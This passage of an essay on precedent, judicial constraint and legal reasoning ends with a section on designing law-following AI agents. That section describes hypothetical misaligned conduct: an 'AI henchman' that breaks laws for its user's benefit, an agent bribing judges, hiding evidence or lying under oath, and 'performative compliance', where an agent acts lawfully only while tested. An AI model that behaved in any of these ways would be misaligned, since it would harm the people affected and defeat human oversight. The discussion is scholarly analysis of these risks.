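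Roberts found support in the first Congress. In 1789 the House deleted words that would have made the foreign secretary "removable by the President", in case they looked like a grant of power from Congress. It substituted a clause that assumed the president already had the power. In Roberts's view, this settled that the removal power comes from the Constitution, so Congress can't reduce it.

He then went through the factors for overruling:

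- **Reasoning.** The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. Roberts called that executive power, and the Court had said in 1988 that even the commission of 1935 had some.
- **Consistency.** In 2010 and 2020 the Court had refused to extend the precedent to agencies with a different structure.
- **Workability.** Lower-court judges disagreed about which agencies it protected.
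- **Reliance.** Congress had designed agencies around the precedent, but Roberts did not count this as legitimate reliance, because Congress had gained power that the Constitution gives to the president.

Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, thought the 1935 decision should have settled the case, because it had upheld the same clause against the same challenge. She pointed out that impeachment is the only means of removing officials that the Constitution mentions. Parliament had often limited the Crown's power to dismiss officers, so she doubted that the framers understood "executive power" to include an unlimited power of removal. On her reading, the House in 1789 debated whether the president could remove officers without the Senate's consent, and did not decide whether Congress could set conditions on removal.

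She also relied on what elected politicians had done since. Congress first protected a commission of this kind in 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted such laws. Within weeks of the 1935 ruling, the House added the same protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, expressly to follow the decision. She found little sign that the 1935 rule was unworkable. The Court had needed to revisit multimember commissions only once, in 1958, and she blamed the recent confusion in the lower courts on the Supreme Court's emergency orders. She expected more confusion from the new rule because the majority exempted the Federal Reserve and left open whether the rule covers the Tax Court.

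Roberts has the stronger argument about the reasoning of the 1935 decision. Hardly anyone now believes that the FTC exercises no executive power, and Slaughter did not argue this. But Sotomayor could rely on a different rationale from *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), in which seven justices upheld job protection for a prosecutor who plainly exercised executive power, because the protection did not unduly interfere with the president's duties.

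Her argument about reliance is stronger than his answer. If Congress's reliance is illegitimate because the precedent misread the Constitution, then reliance can never save a precedent the justices think is wrong, and only those precedents need saving. Roberts himself suggested in 2020, in an opinion that Alito and Kavanaugh joined, that Congress might fix another agency's defects by turning it into a multimember commission.

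### Another overruling the next day

On June 30, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the same six justices overruled a second precedent, a 2001 decision known as *Colorado II*. That decision had upheld federal limits on how much a political party could spend in coordination with its own candidates, because a donor could otherwise evade the cap on gifts to a candidate by giving to the party. Most of the appeals judges who heard the new case questioned *Colorado II*, but their court followed it.

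Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, asked how egregious the error was, what its effects were, and who had relied on it. He argued that later decisions had required a closer fit between such limits and the danger of corruption, and that disclosure and a ban on earmarking gifts were enough. He also thought the limits had weakened parties relative to outside groups, and he did not count those groups' reliance on the resulting advantage.

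Kagan answered that the majority had mostly explained how it would have voted in 2001. She calculated that a donor, who may give a candidate $7,000, could now route about $550,000 to the campaign through party committees without earmarking any of it. If the justices were worried about outside groups, she added, they could reconsider the rulings that let those groups spend without limit. She described the decision as one of several that had overturned settled law because of "a new majority's new outlook".

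The seats fit her description closely. *Colorado II* was a five-to-four decision, and only Clarence Thomas, who dissented, is still on the Court. Six of the other eight justices have successors who voted as they had. The other two, O'Connor and Ginsburg, voted to uphold the limits, but their successors, Alito and Barrett, voted against them, which raised the votes against the limits from four to six.

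### How often do justices follow precedents they dislike?

The Supreme Court rarely overturns its own rulings. According to the Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, 236 (0.8%) of the Court's 29,202 rulings through the 2024 term overturned an earlier one.

| Terms | Rulings | Overturned a precedent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1964 | 2,531 | 30 | 1.2% |
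| 1965–1984 | 3,269 | 69 | 2.1% |
| 1985–2004 | 2,209 | 44 | 2.0% |
| 2005–2024 | 1,471 | 21 | 1.4% |

Axios' *The Supreme Court hands Trump — and itself — more power* (2026) describes the Court as "increasingly willing to cast off constraints". Counts of overruled precedents through 2024 do not show such an increase. In the 2025–26 term, the Court overruled a precedent in at least two of 57 argued cases (3.5%), but one term is too short to establish a trend.

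These percentages are also weak evidence that precedent restrains the justices, because most cases give them no reason to overrule anything. If parties seriously asked for an overruling in 20 cases out of 1,000 and got it in 14, the rate would be 1.4% of all cases but 70% of requests. The counts also don't measure importance, since a single decision like *Dobbs* affects more people than dozens of rulings on court procedure. And the Court can remove most of a precedent's effect without saying so. *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), an official list from GPO, warns that readers must sometimes infer an overruling from related cases.

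Harold Spaeth and Jeffrey Segal, the political scientists behind the attitudinal model, devised a more direct test in *Majority Rule or Minority Will* (1999). They looked only at justices who had dissented from a precedent, because a justice who agreed with it from the start might follow it later without being influenced by it. When the same issue came back, the dissenters accepted the precedent in only about 12% of their votes and kept to their original position in the rest.

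Justice Byron White dissented from the 1987 decision on evidence about a murder's effect on the victim's family, followed it in 1989 because it was by then a precedent, and voted to overrule it in 1991. Under the test, his 1989 vote would count for stare decisis and his 1991 vote against it.

The 12% figure probably understates the influence of precedent across all of the Court's work. The Court mostly hears legally open disputes, so in the later cases in such a study, a dissenter can usually make a reasonable argument that the precedent doesn't apply. But a change of judges matters most in these contested cases, and the dissenters rarely followed the precedent in them.

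In a 2001 article, James Spriggs and Thomas Hansford studied which precedents from the 1945 to 1992 terms the Court later overruled. They found that the Court was more likely to overrule a precedent when its ideology had moved away from that precedent. Legal considerations also mattered. The Court was less likely to overrule precedents that interpreted statutes, as Brandeis's argument implies, and more likely to overrule precedents it had already criticised or narrowed.

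Earlier criticism of a precedent is hard to classify. In principle it is a legal reason for overruling it, because a rule that no longer fits the surrounding cases is a poor guide. But a new majority can narrow a precedent it dislikes and later cite the narrowing as grounds for overruling it. Roberts wrote the 2010 and 2020 opinions that he relied on in *Slaughter*. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that as recently as 2021 the Court had declined to decide whether *Humphrey's Executor* should stand.

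### New judges or better arguments?

If legal arguments lead a court to overrule a precedent, we would expect some justices who sat in the earlier case to change their minds. If appointments lead to the overruling, we would expect the justices who sat in both cases to vote as before and the new justices' votes to change the result.

| Overruling | Earlier decision | Justices who sat in both | Changed sides |
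|---|---|---|---|
| *Legal Tender Cases* (1871) | *Hepburn* (1870) | 7 | 0 |
| *West Coast Hotel* (1937) | *Tipaldo* (1936) | 9 | 1 |
| *Payne* (1991) | *Booth* (1987) | 7 | 0 |
| *Dobbs* (2022) | *Casey* (1992) | 1 | 0 |
| Party spending (2026) | *Colorado II* (2001) | 1 | 0 |
| *Slaughter* (2026) | *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) | 0 | – |

*West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* is the exception, because the law changed while the judges stayed the same. The Court upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women ten months after striking down New York's, because Owen Roberts changed sides. The justices had voted privately in December 1936, two months before Franklin Roosevelt announced the plan to add justices that popular accounts credit for the switch. Roosevelt's landslide re-election that November may have had some influence. Roberts himself said he had voted against New York's law because the state's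 lawyers had not asked the Court to overrule its 1923 precedent against minimum wages.

People remember most of the other cases in the table because of the appointments, so the table can't show how often justices change their minds in general. *Humphrey's Executor* is a counterexample. Four justices who had joined the sweeping opinion in *Myers* were still on the Court nine years later, and all four joined the ruling that rejected much of it.

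New justices may be right about the law even when their appointment clearly caused an overruling. None of the justices who accepted racial segregation in 1896 was still alive when *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) rejected it in public schools, and few people now think the older decision was correct. Marshall's complaint in *Payne* therefore identifies a cause without showing that the result was mistaken.

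Originalists hold that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had for the public that adopted it. In their view, a mistaken precedent never stated the law, so overruling it changes only what courts say and enforce. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2019 that the Court should not follow a demonstrably erroneous precedent. H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about the scorer in a game, whose rulings are final but can still be wrong.

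This view explains how *Slaughter* could be a correction, but it assumes that the original meaning is clear enough to show the error. Both sides in *Slaughter* quoted Madison and Hamilton. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses Roberts of cherry-picking the evidence, while Roberts thought Sotomayor had built her case on two passing comments. When historical evidence supports two readings, a judge's own outlook can still influence which one the judge chooses, even under an originalist method.

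The answer also depends on what one wants to know. Suppose a government lawyer had asked in March 2025 whether the president could lawfully fire Slaughter. A lawyer who followed precedent would have said no. One who followed Holmes and predicted the Supreme Court's decision would probably have said yes, and an originalist who agreed with Roberts would have said that the president had always had that power. Ross might have answered that the precedent's validity was fading, since fewer Supreme Court justices felt bound by it.

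### Democratic control or capture?

Presidents nominate federal judges and the Senate confirms them, so voters indirectly choose who interprets the Constitution. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1957 that this keeps the Court from resisting a lasting national majority for long. Presidents had appointed a new justice every 22 months on average, so a two-term president could expect to appoint four. On this view, voters could not realistically have reversed *Hepburn* by amending the Constitution, but new appointments corrected it within fifteen months.

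The same facts can look like capture, in which a faction takes over an office and uses it for its own ends. Vacancies depend on when justices die or choose to retire. Jimmy Carter filled no seats in four years, while Trump filled three in his first term. The Senate refused to consider Barack Obama's nominee for almost eight months before the 2016 election, but confirmed Barrett eight days before the 2020 one. Justices serve for life, so a party can keep its majority on the Court long after voters have turned against the party.

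Both sides can cite *Slaughter*. Trump had appointed three of the six justices who enlarged his power, and the decision set aside a design that elected Congresses and presidents had supported for over a century. But Roberts argued mainly on democratic grounds that voters can't hold a president responsible for officials he cannot fire. And in February, two of Trump's three appointees had voted against his tariffs.

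The next Democratic president will provide a better test. Under *Slaughter*, that president may fire Republican commissioners without cause, as Trump fired Slaughter. If the same justices allow it, they will at least be applying a general rule, although the rule may suit people who want weaker regulators. If they find an exception, the charge of capture will be much harder to answer.

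## Can the duty to give reasons constrain judges?

The reason Roberts gave in *Slaughter* covers presidents of both parties, whatever the justices think of their policies. In the 1950s a group of American law professors argued that judges who have to give general reasons of this kind cannot decide however they like. Scholars call the group the legal process school, after *The Legal Process*, the teaching materials that Henry Hart and Albert Sacks of Harvard circulated in 1958. (Henry Hart was not related to the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart.) The school agreed with the realists that judges make law and choose between policies, but it tried to show how they could do so without acting like legislators.

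### Hart and Sacks

According to *The Making of "The Legal Process"* (Eskridge and Frickey, 1994), by the early 1940s most American scholars of public law saw law as a means of carrying out social policy. Nazi officials also used law this way, so American writers had to explain what made their own law more legitimate. They pointed to its basis in principle and to its open, democratic procedures. Henry Hart combined these ideas with the view that each institution is good at some decisions and bad at others. He had seen this during the war at the Office of Price Administration, which drew up economic plans for the whole country while handling many individual problems.

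Hart and Sacks began with the principle of institutional settlement. People who live together disagree about what the rules should be, but they can agree on procedures for deciding them. Once the proper body has followed the proper procedure, everyone should treat its decision as binding until it is properly changed. So a judge who thinks a statute is foolish must still apply it.

The next task is to match each question to the institution suited to answering it. A legislature can investigate a whole industry, raise taxes and set an arbitrary number, such as a speed limit. An agency can employ specialists and revise its rules as it learns. A court hears two sides argue about one dispute, so it is suited to extending an accepted principle to new facts. Kennedy (2021) notes in *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought* that Hart and Sacks also counted private people who make their own arrangements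 as lawmakers, and considered them the most important ones.

Judges still have to make some law. Henry Hart taught this through an 1854 Massachusetts case about a railroad's liability for damage to goods it had stored after a journey. He accepted that the court had to create a rule. But Eskridge and Frickey report that he criticized Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw for asking what would be a good rule, as a legislator might, instead of applying a basic principle and explaining how. Hart and Sacks called the proper method reasoned elaboration. The judge must justify her decision with general reasons that are drawn from the law's purposes and consistent with how courts apply the law elsewhere. Kennedy, in *A Critique of the Hart & Sacks Legal Process Materials*, describes this as their answer to the awkward fact that unelected judges with long terms make some of a democracy's law.

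Lon Fuller, another Harvard professor, explained why courts in particular owe people reasons. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, an essay he circulated in the 1950s, he compared the ways people take part in decisions that affect them. People vote in elections and bargain in trade, but the parties to a lawsuit present evidence and reasoned arguments. If the judge could ignore the arguments, taking part would be pointless. A party who argues that she should win also has to give a reason, which commits her to saying that anyone else in her position should win too.

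Fuller thought this also limits what courts can do well. He described a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. If one museum gets the Renoir, the other may care less about the Cézanne and more about another painting, so every allocation affects all the others. No argument about a single painting can settle which museum should have it. Fuller thought bargaining or management handles such problems better than a trial.

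### Four hundred water containers

A statute that researchers later put to real judges shows how reasoned elaboration works. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, described a law against "littering, disposing, or depositing any form of garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" in a national wildlife preserve. The defendants left 400 reusable ten-gallon water dispensers in a desert preserve on the Mexican border, meaning to refill them, so that people crossing illegally could drink. A judge who followed Hart and Sacks might reason like this:

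1. **Identify the court's question.** Congress has already decided to protect preserves, and elected officials make immigration policy. The court has to decide only whether the dispensers are "junk" or "debris".
2. **Attribute a purpose to the statute.** Hart and Sacks told judges to assume that legislators are reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes. A reasonable purpose here is to stop people leaving unwanted things that spoil the land and injure animals.
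3. **Check that the words can bear the reading.** "Garbage", "refuse", "junk" and "debris" all describe things that people have finished with. A dispenser that its owner plans to refill is not one of them.
4. **Try the reading on other cases.** It allows a biologist to leave a camera in place for a month and a camper to leave her tent for the afternoon. It penalises both if they never come back. These results seem sensible.
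5. **State the reason generally.** "Things left for continued use are not debris" also protects construction workers who leave water for themselves while they build a fence to keep migrants out.

The last step constrains judges the most. A judge who likes the aid workers and dislikes the fence, or the reverse, has to treat them alike. The second step constrains judges much less. Another judge could say that the statute's purpose is to keep preserves free of man-made objects, so 400 plastic dispensers plainly violate it. Her reason is just as general, and it also treats both groups alike. Real judges divided on this point in *United States v. Millis* (2010), when a federal appeals court voted two to one to overturn an aid volunteer's conviction for leaving bottles of water in an Arizona refuge.

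Later critics argued that the legal process school had assumed a consensus on purposes. Legislators with opposed aims often accept the same words because the words are vague, and then the statute has no single purpose to elaborate. Henry Hart was more optimistic, telling his students that social ordering was about making a larger pie rather than dividing one of fixed size. That was harder to believe during the conflicts over civil rights and Vietnam, and Kennedy dates the abrupt fall from prominence of the school's teaching materials to the early 1970s. Eskridge and Frickey think the school's ideas made a comeback in the 1980s. The criticism is fair for statutes that patch over a bitter dispute, but it has less force for matters like the storage of railroad freight, and a great deal of law is closer to the freight example.

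### Neutral principles and *Brown*

Herbert Wechsler of Columbia applied a similar demand to constitutional cases in a 1959 lecture, *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law*. He argued that a court should strike down a law only for reasons that "transcend any immediate result". If judges protect a civil rights march because marching is speech, they must be ready to protect a segregationists' march too.

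*Brown v. Board of Education* troubled Wechsler more than any other decision. He expected it to do lasting good, but he could not find the principle behind it. The Court had relied partly on evidence that segregated schools made Black children feel inferior. Wechsler doubted that the case depended on this evidence, because the Court later ended segregation on public beaches, golf courses and buses in brief orders with hardly any explanation. He thought the real issue was freedom of association, which segregation denies to people who want to mix, while integration forces association on people who do not. He wanted to believe that a neutral principle favoured the first group, but admitted that he had not yet written an opinion that justified favouring them.

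Charles Black of Yale replied in 1960 that the principle was easy to find. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to keep Black people in an inferior position, he argued, and everyone in the South knew that segregation was meant to do that. He seems right about *Brown*. But several neutral principles support the decision, including one against holding down a racial group and one against classifying people by race at all. These two conflict over university admissions that favour Black applicants. When the Supreme Court ruled against such admissions in 2023, the majority and the dissenters both claimed to be following *Brown*. Requiring neutrality can stop a judge from changing principles between cases, but it gives her little help in choosing which principle to adopt in the first place.

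Henry Hart hoped that discussion among judges would help constrain them. In a 1959 article he complained that the justices took on too many cases to have enough time for "the maturing of collective thought". Thurman Arnold, a realist and former federal appeals judge, answered in 1960 with an article called *Professor Hart's Theology*. He wrote that no such process existed and that conferences only harden the views of people who already hold strong ones. If Arnold was right, giving reasons to colleagues would change the wording of opinions but not the votes. However, he had spent only two years as a judge, and there is now some evidence against his view.

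### Fit and justification

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed two tests for choosing among principles. A reading of the law must fit past statutes and decisions well enough to count as an interpretation of them. If more than one reading passes, the judge should adopt the one that makes those statutes and decisions most defensible as a matter of political morality. Wellman's *Dworkin and the Legal Process Tradition* traces Dworkin's approach to several problems back to the school of Hart and Sacks.

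One of Dworkin's examples was an English case, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. A careless driver had injured a woman's husband and children, killing one daughter. She was at home at the time, saw her family in hospital about two hours later, and suffered severe shock. Courts had already compensated people who suffered shock at or near the scene of an accident, so a rule that compensated only physical injuries would fail the test of fit. A rule that compensated emotional injuries only if they were suffered at the scene matches more of the past decisions, but Dworkin rejected it because no principle justified drawing the line there.

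He thought two better readings remained. On one, careless people must pay for any injury they could reasonably have foreseen. The other adds an exception where the damages would be ruinous and far out of proportion to the fault. A judge cannot choose between them on precedent alone. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing judges with AI models, Caputo (2026) cites the case as one where several resolutions fit precedent, so the judge has to turn to considerations such as justice or policy.

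The obvious objection is that judges with different politics will find different readings best. A judge who worries about victims will probably prefer the first rule, and one who worries about the cost of insurance the second. Dworkin accepted that a judge's political convictions affect this choice, but he held that one answer can still be the best even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. That may be true, but a litigant cannot rely on an answer that her judge doesn't see. Judges must also use their own judgment to decide how much fit is enough, and a judge who dislikes a line of cases can call it a mistake.

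The outcome in *McLoughlin* is a little more encouraging. All five law lords ruled for the mother, although some relied on foreseeability and others wanted limits based on how close the claimant was to the accident. The law lords later adopted the stricter limits and rejected claims by relatives of people who died in the Hillsborough football stadium crush. Hanretty found no left-right pattern in the law lords' disagreements, so judges can favour different readings without voting by party.

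### Judges, lawyers, students and the public

These arguments don't settle the empirical question of whether legal reasoning restrains a judge's politics in practice. Kahan and Hoffman, who had earlier worked on the study of the *Scott v. Harris* video, tested this with colleagues by asking 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public whether the water dispensers were debris. Half of each group read that the defendants were helping migrants. The other half read that they were building a border fence and had left the water for themselves. The researchers considered this difference legally irrelevant to whether the dispensers were debris.

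Who the defendants were had a large effect on the public's judgments. Among people who valued hierarchy and individual self-reliance, 77% found a violation when the defendants were aid workers and 41% when they were fence builders. Among people who valued equality and collective responsibility, the figures were 52% and 74%.

A second problem concerned a police officer who leaked confidential information to a family planning centre. The law punished officials who "knowingly violate" a ban on such leaks, and he said he had not known about the ban. Some participants read that the centre gave out free information on birth control and abortion services, while others read that it was a religious centre counselling women on alternatives to abortion. Members of the public split almost evenly on whether he was guilty, and again tended to favour the side they sympathised with.

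Averaged over both problems, members of the public were 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that result suited their values, give or take 6 points. The estimate for lawyers was 2 points, give or take 14, and for judges it was −5, give or take 12. Law students fell between the public and the judges. The study found no sign of bias among the judges, though the margin of error leaves room for an effect of up to about 7 points.

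The judges were not unusually open-minded, since values divided them on climate change and marijuana much as they divided the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training protects people from this bias only when they reason about law. They connect this protection with Llewellyn's "situation sense", lawyers' trained ability to recognise what kind of case they are looking at.

Both statutes were ambiguous, but large majorities of the lawyers and judges still agreed on what they meant. Cases like these look hard to an outsider and fairly easy to a professional. Between a quarter and two-fifths of lawyers, depending on their values and the version they read, thought the dispensers were debris. But who stood to benefit did not explain the disagreement. In the realists' terms, the law left some room for choice, and something other than partisanship determined the choice.

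The experiment changed only a fact that the law treats as irrelevant. Many hard cases depend on values that the law makes relevant, as when a judge must decide whether a punishment is cruel. Kahan and colleagues discuss a 1999 study by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, who gave judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters murder. The judges' politics did not affect whether they would admit the research as evidence, but did correlate with how much weight they gave it in deciding whether the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues don't count the second result as bias, because that question calls for a moral judgment. That is a reasonable use of the term "bias", but a judge's politics may still affect whether a prisoner is executed.

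The participants were also volunteers with nothing at stake, and none sat on a federal court.

### A colleague who can object

In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, Cross and Tiller found evidence that one judge from the other party can hold a panel to an inconvenient doctrine. The evidence came from cases on *Chevron*, the doctrine of deference to federal agencies. The table gives the share of panels that deferred to the agency in 155 politically coded decisions from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., between 1991 and 1995.

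| Panel | Deferring suited the majority's politics | Deferring went against them |
|---|---|---|
| All from one party | 71% (10 of 14) | 33% (7 of 21) |
| Two from one party, one from the other | 84% (37 of 44) | 62% (47 of 76) |

When deference led to an unwelcome result, panels with judges from both parties deferred 29 percentage points more often than panels with judges from only one. That estimate rests on few cases, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 to 51 points. Even mixed panels deferred 22 points less often when the result was unwelcome than when it was welcome, so doctrine and politics both seem to matter.

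A court could also avoid *Chevron* by declaring a statute clear, since the doctrine applied only to unclear statutes. Cross and Tiller stress that nobody can prove from a single opinion that the judges did this insincerely. A pattern across many cases is better evidence, and it suggests that politics can influence decisions most where a doctrine first requires a judgment call.

Two judges may give way to a third they can outvote because she makes them notice that they are bending the doctrine. Cross and Tiller think this is more likely than fear of reversal, which is a weak explanation. The Supreme Court could review very few of these cases, and its majority was Republican, yet Republican panels often deferred to liberal agencies. If they are right, Henry Hart was partly right against Arnold, because reasons do constrain judges, though mainly when a colleague is motivated to check them.

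The legal scholar Pauline Kim has rejected this account. Linkous and Tiller reply in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine* that her alternative ignores the part doctrine plays in judges' strategy and deliberation. The effect may also not last. Larsen and Devins (2026) warn that separate opinions written to show loyalty to a "partisan team" would undermine the idea that legal reasoning can persuade judges. A majority that expects such a dissent whatever it writes has little reason to change its opinion to avoid one. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

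### Do precedents change how justices vote?

The Supreme Court is the hardest test of whether giving reasons constrains judges. The justices choose their cases, and Kritzer and Richards point out in *Jurisprudential Regimes and Supreme Court Decisionmaking* that no mechanical method can decide the ones they take. So it makes little sense to look for precedents that dictate results. Richards and Kritzer (2002), in *Jurisprudential Regimes in Supreme Court Decision Making*, had suggested looking for "regimes" instead. A regime is a framework the justices create that sets out which facts matter and how closely to examine a law.

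Their main example dates from 1972, when the Court struck down a Chicago ban on picketing near schools. The ban made an exception for labour disputes, so it depended on what the pickets were saying. The same day, in *Grayned v. City of Rockford*, the Court upheld a ban on noise near schools that applied to everyone. Since then, laws that restrict speech because of its content have faced strict scrutiny, so the government must show a compelling reason and a closely tailored law. Neutral rules about time, place or noise face a milder test.

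Richards and Kritzer compared which facts predicted the justices' votes before and after 1972, and reported a shift that matched the new framework.

Lax and Rader (2010), in *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making*, objected that the standard statistical test treats every vote as independent, although all nine justices respond to the same case. If votes within a case have a correlation of 0.3, nine of them carry only as much information as about 2.6 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.3)). Treating them as nine independent votes makes ordinary variation look like real change. Lax and Rader instead used a randomisation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a shift as large as the one observed, and found little evidence that precedents affect voting.

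Kritzer and Richards (2010), in *Taking and testing jurisprudential regimes seriously*, answered that they had never relied on that one test. They had also required any shift to make legal sense, and had discarded two statistically significant shifts that didn't. When they redid the analysis to allow for the grouping of votes, some but not all of their original results held. Using more years of data, Bartels and O'Geen (2015), in *The Nature of Legal Change on the U.S. Supreme Court*, found evidence of sudden change, gradual change and stability in the same body of free speech cases. A clean break in 1972 now looks doubtful as a full account, but doctrine may still have an effect.

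In *The Constraining Capacity of Legal Doctrine on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Bartels (2009) asked whether some doctrines leave less room for ideology than others. He analysed 4,985 votes in 570 free speech cases from 1953 to 1998, with a model that allows for differences between cases and between years. After *Grayned*, ideology had about 40% less influence on votes under strict scrutiny than under the milder test for neutral rules. He found no reliable difference before *Grayned*.

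Justices' ideology mattered about as much under doctrines that required them to defer to the government as under the middle test, which favours neither side. Cross and Tiller similarly found that an instruction to defer had little effect by itself on panels without a dissenter.

Strict scrutiny constrains a justice only if she accepts that it applies. In *Hill v. Colorado* (2000), the Court considered a law against approaching people without their consent outside health clinics in order to protest or counsel them. Six justices called the law neutral and upheld it under a milder test. The three dissenters, all conservatives, thought it plainly targeted opponents of abortion.

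## Should a law-following AI predict courts or interpret the law itself?

In *Hill*, both the majority and the dissenters claimed to be following the Court's free speech precedents. An AI agent designed to follow the law needs some way to choose between such conflicting readings. Its designers could tell it to treat as lawful whatever it predicts a proper court would hold lawful (the court-prediction standard), or to follow the reading that legal sources and reasoning best support (the best-interpretation standard).

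### The AI henchman

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, made the fullest case for building such agents. They have in mind systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such an agent could be completely loyal to its user and still break the law whenever the expected benefit to the user exceeded the expected cost. They call it an AI henchman and compare it to Holmes's bad man. A henchman would often obey the law, like the drug smuggler in an earlier version of the paper (2025) who keeps to the speed limit so that the police have no reason to stop him. But if the supplier with a one-in-four chance of having to pay for his breach put a henchman in charge of his business, the henchman would break the contract.

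Comparing a henchman to Holmes's bad man may be unfair to Holmes. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the philosopher David Luban, who distinguishes the bad man from a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and then obstructs the people trying to collect. On that reading, a henchman is closer to the very bad man.

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents, at least in sensitive government jobs, to act as if the law obliges them, whether or not they feel any obligation. Such an agent would behave like someone who takes Hart's internal point of view, and so would refuse an illegal order even when nobody would find out.

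They illustrate the danger with a prison inmate who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the doses. The inmate can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue. The relevant statute covers only a "person", the state may be immune, and the medical staff believed the note.

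Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, doubts that punishing an AI agent itself would help. Developers have little reason to build in penalties that would cost them business, people may be unable to shut down an agent more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether the threat would deter it. These are good reasons to prevent illegal conduct through design rather than rely on punishment afterwards.

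O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey constitutional law, the core of criminal law and basic rules about injuring others. They don't ask agents to obey every law or avoid all legal risk.

### Law or a developer's values?

Developers already train models to refuse some requests on ethical grounds, but the public did not choose those ethics. According to the earlier version of the article, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of "1943 German soldiers" in early 2024, and critics blamed the political views of the company's employees. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate constraint in a country where people disagree about values. Elected legislatures enact law, people largely agree on where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about what it means, whereas ethics has no comparable procedure.

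*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) accepts most of this but calls law a "lower bound", because the law permits a great deal of harmful conduct. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) objects that laws can lag behind society and embody the biases of dominant groups. It also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests and differently once people stop watching. That is a serious problem, but it would affect an agent trained on a developer's values just as much.

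The argument from legitimacy is strongest where a legislature or court has answered the question. Where the law leaves it open, the answer has to come from another source, and the agent's conduct has public authority only if that source does. A court has some public authority, much more than a method of interpretation that a company's engineers picked.

### Predicting a court

O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice between the standards open but find prediction "more intuitively appealing". Courts settle disputes when the law is unclear, so an agent that predicts them defers to an existing human authority. An agent that relied on its own judgment might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and destabilise the legal order by acting on them. People can also check forecasts against later rulings, but they may struggle to tell an agent's honest reading of a statute from a rationalisation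 of what its user wants.

A law-following agent can predict courts without being a henchman by asking what a court would decide if someone brought the case, rather than asking, as a henchman does, what will happen to its user. In the supplier's case, it would treat the money as owed, however unlikely the buyer was to collect it.

The standard also does not depend on Holmes's theory of what law is. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that someone who rejects the theory may still reasonably use predictions when the law is uncertain. Hart himself accepted that lawyers could do this when advising clients.

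Another problem with the standard is that some rules bind the government but will probably never come before a court. For example, American judges have mostly declined to decide whether a president needed Congress's approval for a particular military operation. An agent could correctly predict that a court would dismiss such a case, but this wouldn't show that the operation was lawful.

An agent might also count on its own power to change the outcome. It could bribe or threaten a judge, hide evidence, lie under oath or persuade the president to pardon its user. Each would make punishment less likely without making the original act legal.

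Finally, someone has to choose which court the agent should predict, and sometimes which judge. In an immigration court like Miami's, an agent that predicted whichever judge was assigned the case could give opposite answers about identical applications.

### What may a prediction take into account?

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the federal courts. Under *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), a federal court generally applies state law when it hears a state-law dispute between citizens of different states. If the state's decisions don't settle the point, the federal judges make an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues, citing an example from the law professor Stephen Sachs, note that the judges could not properly base that guess on knowing that the swing justice takes bribes. They argue that an AI agent's predictions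 should be subject to similar limits.

Bribery is an easy case, but it is harder to say whether the agent may consider which president appointed the judges. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler's figures on appeals panels suggest that considering this would improve its predictions. But then the same act could be lawful before one panel and unlawful before another panel of the same court.

If designers forbid the agent to consider who appointed a judge, it has to predict judges who have no politics and reason well from legal sources, which is nearly the same as working out the best interpretation. So the stricter the limits on prediction, the closer it comes to interpretation. One workable compromise would let the agent use everything judges have published, including their dissents and the methods they say they follow, but not who appointed them. This compromise is imperfect because a judge's opinions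 also reveal her politics.

### Interpreting the law directly

An agent can apply the best-interpretation standard even when no court will rule on the question. It can also conclude that a court has made a mistake, just as Hart thought players could say that a scorer was wrong. Suppose a judge misreads a statute and rules that prison officials may withhold medicine as a punishment. An agent that relies on predicting courts would treat the practice as lawful if it expected other courts to follow her, but one that interprets the statute for itself could refuse to take part. However, an agent with a bad theory of interpretation could also ignore a good ruling.

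Someone also has to choose a method of interpretation, which Kolt, Caputo and colleagues list among the decisions designers must make. Their options include textualism and originalism on one side and reading by purpose or intention on the other. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that scholars meeting in Cambridge raised the question of which method to use but did not settle it.

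Choosing a method of interpretation still leaves the agent some discretion. An agent that reads statutes by their purpose would still have to decide what the littering law in the water-dispenser case was for. If a developer chooses the method, the developer's values influence the results, which law-following was supposed to prevent. A legislature could reduce this problem by choosing the method instead. Many American states already have statutes on how judges should read other statutes.

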